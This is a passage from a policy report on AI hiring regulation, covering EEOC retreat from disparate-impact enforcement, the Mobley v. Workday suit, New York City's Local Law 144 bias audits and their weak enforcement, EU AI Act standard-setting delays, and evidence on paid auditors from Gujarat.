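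One of the closed charges came from a former Amazon delivery driver named Cross, who complained that strict quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this hurt women more. Cross sued the EEOC in October 2025, arguing that the law requires it to investigate such charges. The dispute did not involve AI, which helps show that the administration objected to disparate impact claims in general. Hiring software was one of many subjects affected.

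Ignorance of AI is a poor explanation for the reversal, because the agency had already worked out how to apply its law to software, and its enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028 named technology in hiring as a priority. Losing statisticians will make it harder for a later administration to resume the work, but it doesn't explain why this administration stopped it.

### The Justice Department's opinion

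In February 2026, Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether disparate impact was constitutional as the EEOC applied it. On June 9, the office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's approach, including the 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional.

The office argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who can be liable for a disparity alone have a reason to consider race to eliminate it. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office argued that the government cannot pressure private employers to do so either. It cited the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held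 in 2009 that this violated Title VII.

The same concern could arise with an algorithm, because a developer who keeps retraining a model until every racial group clears the four-fifths threshold is making design choices with race in mind. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, but the line between doing that and choosing the model with the smallest disparity is not obvious.

The office thought disparate impact could survive as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would then need only a rational business reason for a practice, and officials would presume that aptitude tests and background checks were job-related. Workers would have to prove that a specific practice had caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well. The office also called the validation rules too burdensome, counting 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation,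 depending on the type of study.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group that welcomed the opinion as clearing the way for "a true meritocracy". Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the AI documents, takes the opposite view of merit in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the disparate impact doctrine protects qualified people of every background by testing whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Without that protection, software may reject them for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

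The office's constitutional concern is serious, and the Supreme Court raised a version of it in a 2015 housing case. The office's reading of the statute is less convincing. In *Griggs* the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replied that the case at least involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. But Congress later required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, partly to undo a 1989 decision that had left the burden of persuasion on workers. Presuming that tests are job-related comes close to putting that burden back on workers.

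The office's interpretation would make most claims about hiring algorithms very hard to win. An employer could nearly always give a rational reason for using software that sorts thousands of résumés, and a model's bias may come from its training data rather than anyone's intent.

The opinion does not bind courts. Lawyers and labor economists told Bloomberg Government that it also cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. The opinion expressly excludes the age discrimination law, although Cross's charge, which the EEOC had closed nine months earlier, included an age claim.

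### The guidelines in late 2026

The EEOC does not appear to have finished rescinding the 1978 guidelines by early December 2026. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned final action in November, to take effect in January 2027. By October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines therefore seem to be formally in force, although the EEOC no longer intends to use them. The federal personnel office has already removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. It still requires federal agencies to use job-related tests.

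The EEOC is removing different parts of its policy by different procedures, and the less binding a text is, the easier it has been to remove. The AI documents, which the commission never voted on, disappeared from its website. In October 2026, the members voted to rescind the commission's 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). For the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, the EEOC has planned a final rule without asking for public comments. The guidelines also require records to be kept, including ones that let investigators compare selection rates by race and sex. To remove these requirements, the agency has to go through notice and comment.

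A binding rule on hiring software could also have been repealed, as ONC's disclosure rule for hospital prediction tools was. But that repeal took more than ten months, and ONC had to give reasons that opponents could challenge in court. The EEOC's AI documents had never changed anyone's legal duties, so the agency could withdraw them without going through this process, and withdrawing them did not change the law. National Law Review points out that employers may even be worse off without the 1978 guidelines, since they would lose an officially accepted method of defending a test but could still be sued.

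The EEOC also wants to stop collecting some of the data that could reveal discrimination. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their workers by job category, race and sex (Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency estimates that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year. The reports count employees rather than applicants, so they are not a direct test of hiring software, and losing the applicant records would matter more. Meanwhile, some states and cities have added their own requirements. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of certain hiring tools.

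### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of Title VII's application to hiring software is now a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within minutes of his application.

Workday's main defense was that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that the discrimination laws could cover Workday. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, partly agreed that July. She found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which could make it their "agent", according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case went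 forward on disparate impact, a theory the federal government abandoned in 2025.

The case has continued without the EEOC's help. In May 2025, Lin let people over 40 join a preliminary group action under the age discrimination law. Workday argued that the law did not protect job applicants, but Lin ruled in March 2026 that it did and that the end of *Chevron* deference had not changed this (HR Dive). In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ended.

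On June 22, 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from the state. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Lin let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software used signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to screen people out. The claim closely resembles the chatbot example in the document that the EEOC withdrew. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

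The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In May a magistrate judge ruled that they could not have Workday's bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had curated the data. Employers' lawyers now commonly recommend this arrangement, which lets a company test its software for bias without giving the results to the people the software rejected. The plaintiffs can still analyze any applicant records they obtain, but they must pay for their own experts. Seyfarth doubts that private lawyers will replace the EEOC in such cases, because they have often avoided large hiring suits as too expensive.

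On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify broader classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features, which two companies built with different training data and which each customer configures for itself. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. If Lin decides that their hiring practices differ too much to judge together, many applicants would have to sue alone, often over jobs that pay too little to justify hiring a statistician. The hearing on class certification is due in March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

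## New York City's consumer agency and the hiring audit law

In late 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain hiring software to get a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The law does not depend on how the federal government interprets Title VII. The Council left the detailed rules and enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which licenses businesses, pursues deceptive sales practices and enforces some of the city's pay rules.

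Of the agencies described so far, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) best fits the description of a regulator without AI expertise. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council that DCWP "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The law had passed in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's term, and Mayuga said his administration gave the department no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise. DCWP had not planned for the work either. It explained in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) that the rule was missing from its agenda for the year because it "was not contemplated" when the agenda came out.

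DCWP sought knowledge from outside the agency. It asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for advice on the rules, and in May 2023 it held separate meetings with employers, civil rights advocates and auditors.

### What employers have to do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores résumés or recommends whom to interview. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

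The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. An applicant who distrusts the software may therefore need to apply elsewhere. Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under it, so enforcement depends on the city.

These duties fall on employers, even though most of them rent the software from another company. A city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over a developer in California. The employer therefore has to arrange the audit, even if the vendor holds the data needed for it.

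### Two rounds of comments

The Council wrote the law to cover tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and DCWP had to decide what that meant. Its first proposal, in September 2022, covered a tool if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in another way (National Law Review, *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*).

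DCWP moved the first hearing from October 24 to November 4 because so many people wanted to take part, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace. The department then postponed enforcement, citing the volume of comments, and in December published a second proposal that removed the words "or modify". Under that proposal, a recruiter might rank a candidate sixth, then move the candidate up to third after seeing a high score from the software. The software would have modified the recruiter's conclusion but arguably not overruled it, so the employer might no longer need an audit.

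The responses are in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every tool as one part of a broader review in which no single factor counted most. It wanted DCWP to restore "or modify" and to cover tools that did not carry the most weight. The US Chamber of Commerce instead asked DCWP to cover a tool only when the employer relied on nothing else, and argued that AI helps employers avoid their own unconscious bias. Data & Society, a research institute, objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the department's definition was narrower than the Council had intended.

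DCWP kept the December wording about weight in the final rule, adopted in April 2023. It widened another part of the definition, which in December had covered only software whose developers refined it through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, by dropping that condition. But the wording about weight matters more, because the employer decides how much weight to give a score and usually nobody outside the company can check.

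The commenters also disagreed about auditors. The first proposal excluded only auditors who had been involved in using or developing the tool. The second also excluded anyone with a job at, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The Chamber wanted the looser definition back. It pointed out that auditors had no universal standards or certification, so hiring an outside one did not guarantee a sound audit. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, was also worried about the lack of standards but wanted DCWP to set them. DCWP kept the stricter test of independence but set no professional standards, and a company can still pay the auditor that examines its tool.

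NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one year, asked for an exemption for health care and said the ten-day notice would delay the hiring of nurses. DCWP kept the notice period, but the final rule lets an employer post a general notice on its website in advance, which should avoid most of the delay. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* also lists comments from Workday, which is the defendant in Mobley's lawsuit, and from companies that sell AI audits.

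### A calculation instead of a verdict

The Council defined a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation" but said little about what the auditor should evaluate. That could have included whether a tool measures anything the job requires, or whether it treats disabled applicants fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum urged DCWP to look beyond a single statistic, but DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) required only a calculation and left anything further to the auditor.

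The auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio" by comparing selection rates in the same way as under the federal four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

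A ratio of 0.8 would just satisfy the federal rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might still face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. In one of DCWP's hypothetical examples, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the rule would not require the employer to respond. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, so chance could explain much of the gap.

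Choosing a calculation made sense for a department that knew little about AI or discrimination. Competent auditors working from the same records should get the same ratio, and an official can check the arithmetic. A pass mark would have forced DCWP to decide how much disparity was acceptable, which federal agencies and courts have argued about for decades. But a precise ratio can look like a finding of fairness, even though it depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts.

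Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The final rule requires the auditor to report how many such people there were, but leaves them out of the ratio. Suppose that 20 more people had applied in the example above, that the tool rejected them all, and that nobody knows their sex. The ratio changes with the assumption about who they were:

| The 20 rejected applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
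|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule provides | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| All men | 42% | 40% | 0.96 |
| Ten men and ten women | 45% | 36% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |

The published figure would be 0.80 in every case. The 20 were probably not all women, but people who leave the question blank may differ from those who answer it, and the auditor cannot tell from the ratio alone.

The rule uses a different calculation for tools that give scores. The auditor finds the median score for all applicants and counts how many people in each group scored above it. This can miss a large disparity, because employers often interview only the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers and 90 of them are men, 9 percent of the men and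 1 percent of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.11. Holistic AI, one of the audit companies, warned DCWP in January 2023 that the measure could be misleading when scores fall into two clusters.

Employers can also share an audit. A vendor may combine records from many customers, and a customer can use the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them the tool advances 50 men and 50 women, but at the tenth it advances 50 men and 20 women. The combined ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.94, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.4.

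The rule takes its categories from the federal report on employers' workforces that the EEOC has proposed to abolish. If the EEOC abolishes the report, DCWP may have to write its own list of categories.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

The agency began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. About five months later, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent).

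These numbers do not show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have sent their notices by email. Employers also decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law. Suppose two companies use identical software. The one that gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decision, more than any other factor, needs an audit, while the one that gives equal weight to the score and an interview does not. The students could not see how the employers made their hiring decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or the law does not apply.

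An employer may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Fines for one violation a day at the maximum rate would total $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A company with a poor impact ratio might reasonably decide that publishing it was riskier than withholding it, particularly since no federal agency had promised leniency to employers that published.

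That may be why the published audits looked so good. The reports the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 percent of them were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Employers with good results had less reason to hide them, so this doesn't show that 96 percent of all hiring tools would do as well.

The sample covered only the first months of the law, when some employers were still looking for an auditor. A later search could have found many more audits if companies had just needed more time.

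### What 116 audits contained

In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They still found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that employers, vendors or auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to manage job applications, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

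The search took so long partly because DCWP kept no public collection of the audits. Employers posted them in different places and formats, and some replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could check the data they had taken from it, so they left it out. An applicant who wanted to compare two employers, or see whether a tool had improved, would have had the same trouble.

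The audits often lacked information about applicants' sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues tested how applicants with missing data could change the results, much as in the table above, and found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold. They also criticized audits that combined data without explaining how, and audits that used "test data" instead of real applicants' records. The rule allows test data when an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, but sets no minimum number. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' group, had asked DCWP during the rulemaking whether it would explain how much data was enough.

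Two of the researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the work. The study provides stronger evidence about what the audits fail to establish than about whether the tools discriminate. A reported ratio may be accurate even if it could fall below 0.8 under some assumption about missing applicants.

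The law has still made public some information that employers would otherwise have kept private. Its defenders can also point out that it was a first attempt from which other governments can learn. A fairer criticism may be that applicants cannot compare the software with human recruiters, because no law requires an employer to publish how often its recruiters reject women or Black applicants. One person who wrote to DCWP in 2023 complained that recruiters scan a résumé for ten seconds and decide on instinct. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 for the software cannot tell whether the recruiters would have done better or worse.

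### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. The most detailed published summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of the consulting firm DCI. The firm advises employers on the audits the law requires, so it may benefit from stricter enforcement.

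DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted their results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company could account for more than one of them.

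DCWP took all 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only employers that outsiders had already found. Because these companies had all published something, neither review revealed much about the far larger number of employers that had posted no audit, where the more serious violations would probably be.

Otherwise, DCWP waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, and trying to complain about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

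Six months earlier, Mayuga had testified to the Council that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". A small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law, because an applicant who never learns about a tool has nothing to report, and one who does learn about it may not get through to DCWP.

DCWP had also made little use of the help available to it. The Office of Technology and Innovation had advised on the rules, but DCWP did not consult it when deciding whether companies had broken them. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such decisions but did not use it. Judging by the kinds of violation the Comptroller's staff reported, an official could have found several by reading the audits carefully, without knowing how a machine-learning model works. Lack of AI expertise therefore only partly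 explains what DCWP missed.

The technology office might not have solved the problem on its own. In a separate report on the city's own use of AI in August 2026, the Comptroller's staff found that the office had only partly carried out three recommendations from 2023 and had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. Even so, the office's staff could have helped DCWP question an auditor's methods.

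DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The resource argument is fair, since the Council had given it a new field to regulate without enough staff, but the claim about non-compliance is weaker because DCWP had hardly looked for any. The Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

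DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and check whether employers renewed their audits each year. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

DCWP refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified, though it said it might look at some of them. The largest gap therefore remains. Better handling of complaints will help applicants who know that software has assessed them, but many employers will still use it without applicants or DCWP knowing.

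### A new commissioner in 2026

Weeks after the review, Zohran Mamdani, then about to become mayor, chose Samuel Levine as the department's commissioner. Levine had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. In Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025), Mamdani complained that the city was not enforcing many of its existing laws. He named funding as a critical reason and spoke of doubling DCWP's budget.

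The department has since gained more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to businesses in November. The division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. That case was about pay, but the people who worked on it presumably know how to analyze a company's records, a skill officials also need to recalculate an impact ratio.

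Commissioner Levine set out the administration's plans for AI at the City Council's first citywide hearing on the subject, in October, and in a speech the week before. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the plans emphasize enforcing existing laws. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has proposed rules on AI chatbots, and the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department asks about them.

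But Local Law 144 does not seem to have been a priority so far. DCWP does not appear to have announced a case under the law in 2026, and the public cases and proposals Levine is known for in the city have mostly concerned prices, subscriptions and pay. In August, the department's web page on hiring tools, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the 2023 rule and recordings of the 2023 meetings, but no enforcement actions or newer rule. DCWP may have opened investigations without making them public.

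Some council members want a specialist office. In May, Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. The office would take complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services and recommend enforcement. Hoodline (2026) reports that supporters see the bill as a way to close the gaps in enforcing Local Law 144. An online complaint portal would fix the misdirected phone calls. But to find employers that have wrongly decided the law does not cover them, officials would have to ask companies how they use their software before anyone complains. DCWP has refused to set up a process for that and does not appear to have changed its position.

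## Evidence on industry standards, paid auditors and officials who change sides

New York's consumer agency left the testing of hiring software to auditors whom employers choose and pay. Other agencies have relied on industry committees to write technical standards, or have hired people from the companies they regulate. Some of the best evidence on standards comes from AI regulation, because the European Union built much of its AI law around them. Such evidence on auditors and on officials who change sides comes from other fields, including Indian textile mills and the American patent office.

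### The committee behind Europe's AI standards

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device. Many of these duties are vague. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not define what is appropriate for a hiring tool. Lawmakers left these details to "harmonized standards", which private European bodies write by consensus at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

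Harmonized standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, once the Commission has assessed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity". Officials must then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A committee that decides how to measure bias in a hiring tool therefore comes close to deciding what the law requires.

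That committee is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Its secretariat presented the work to national officials in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The main standards cover risk management, quality management, cybersecurity, trustworthiness and how to assess whether a system complies. Others deal with datasets, bias and computer vision. Participants come from more than 20 countries and include businesses, researchers and consumer groups.

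Businesses have the most seats on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) counted 143 members, with 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies, or 55 percent together. Almost a quarter of those 78 represented US companies, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory put academics at 16 percent and civil society at 9 percent in questions to the European Commission (2025). The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its figures are hard to check because the committee's membership list is not public.

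Employers normally pay for committee members' time and travel, which favors organizations that can spare a specialist for years of meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC (2026), told a CEN and CENELEC seminar that only "professional" standardizers could afford to participate. ETUC can give a formal opinion on a draft, a right it described as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". Only national standards bodies can vote, and ETUC does not have enough experts to send one to each of the 34.

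A head count does not show whose proposals the committee adopted. The Commission also says that it has been much more involved than usual and that several of its officials follow the discussions. But those officials may not notice when a technical choice mainly suits industry, and NHTSA runs the same risk with its A2SCEND consortium.

### How late standards moved the law's deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. When the committee could not meet that date, the Commission moved it to August 2026. But most of the high-risk duties were due to begin that month, so companies would have had almost no time to prepare even if the committee had met the new deadline. By September 2025 the secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

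It told national officials that the standards were delayed because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many participants took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, it would skip the final formal vote, and any comments from the consultation would be held for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and pointed out that working groups and the public could still comment on every draft. But the measures gained time by giving a few people more control over the text and reducing everyone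 else's chance to change it.

The first standard written for the Act came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management framework that covers a company's governance, documentation and control of a system throughout the system's life. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which deal more directly with the product, were still drafts in a 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. A finished standard must still pass the Commission's review, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

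By then the EU had changed the law's timetable. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to make sure companies had the standards and guidelines before the high-risk duties began. National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. Duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to August 2, 2028.

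The Commission had proposed tying the dates even more closely to the standards, with the duties beginning six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. As a result, the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out.

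That was probably the better choice, because a private committee should not be able to postpone a public law by working slowly. But companies may have to comply before they know exactly how. If the standards don't arrive, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", but it would then need the technical knowledge it had hoped the committee would supply.

The delay harms the people the law protects. National authorities were to get enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but they cannot enforce the main duties for hiring software until 16 months later. Systems already on the market when those duties begin generally do not have to comply until their makers change the design significantly. The delay therefore gives companies more time to sell systems that may be exempt from the rules for years.

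A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or composition, and proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considered the matter important because harmonized standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. On November 27, 2026, she asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

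### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on paid auditors comes from a randomized experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got their clients and pay.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

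The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

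- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Checking:** staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
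- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of these plants, unannounced, to check how accurate the ordinary audits were.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. If plants had really been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent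 of readings as compliant.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations when the fund paid it than when the plant did. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones therefore could not explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 28 percent lower at plants in the new system, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This was because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did because a bad result could get them shut down. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants.

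Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomized that step. The changes probably also depend on one another. Checks would do less if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would do little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

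Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the plants nor the regulator can choose the auditor. Plants now pay a fixed price. The safeguard can therefore work with companies paying for the audits, as long as the government stops them from choosing the auditor and bargaining over the fee.

Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in one Indian state, and their caution about other sectors implies that the findings may not apply to AI. They also cite evidence from credit ratings, where a similar conflict of interest arises. One comparison looked at two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

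### What AI audits would need to copy

New York's hiring audits have none of the four safeguards. The employer chooses the auditor and agrees the fee with them, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's calculation or rewards accuracy. The evaluators on Boeing's 737 MAX were even less independent, because they were Boeing employees.

An agency could assign auditors at random and have them paid centrally without knowing anything about machine learning. But it would need a list of competent auditors, which is harder to draw up for AI than for pollution. Gujarat required each audit team to include people with degrees in specified subjects, and all the auditors used standard measuring methods. AI auditors have no generally accepted qualification, so random assignment could prevent a company from picking a lenient auditor and still give it an incompetent one.

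It would be easy to measure a hiring tool's selection rates again, but much harder to repeat the measurements for a bank's chatbot, because someone has to judge each answer. Auditors who are paid a bonus for matching an official's judgment could learn to guess what the official would think.

Failing an audit would also need to have consequences. Gujarat's plants faced a legal limit and a regulator that had punished violators. If a law sets no standard that an AI system must meet, an honest audit may inform the public, but the company has less reason to fix the problems the auditor finds.

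### Two predictions about the revolving door

Critics of the revolving door expect officials to go easy on their future employers. Economists call this the rent-seeking hypothesis. Under the rival human-capital hypothesis, companies pay for expertise, so officials who want good jobs will work hard and enforce the law aggressively to show how much they know.

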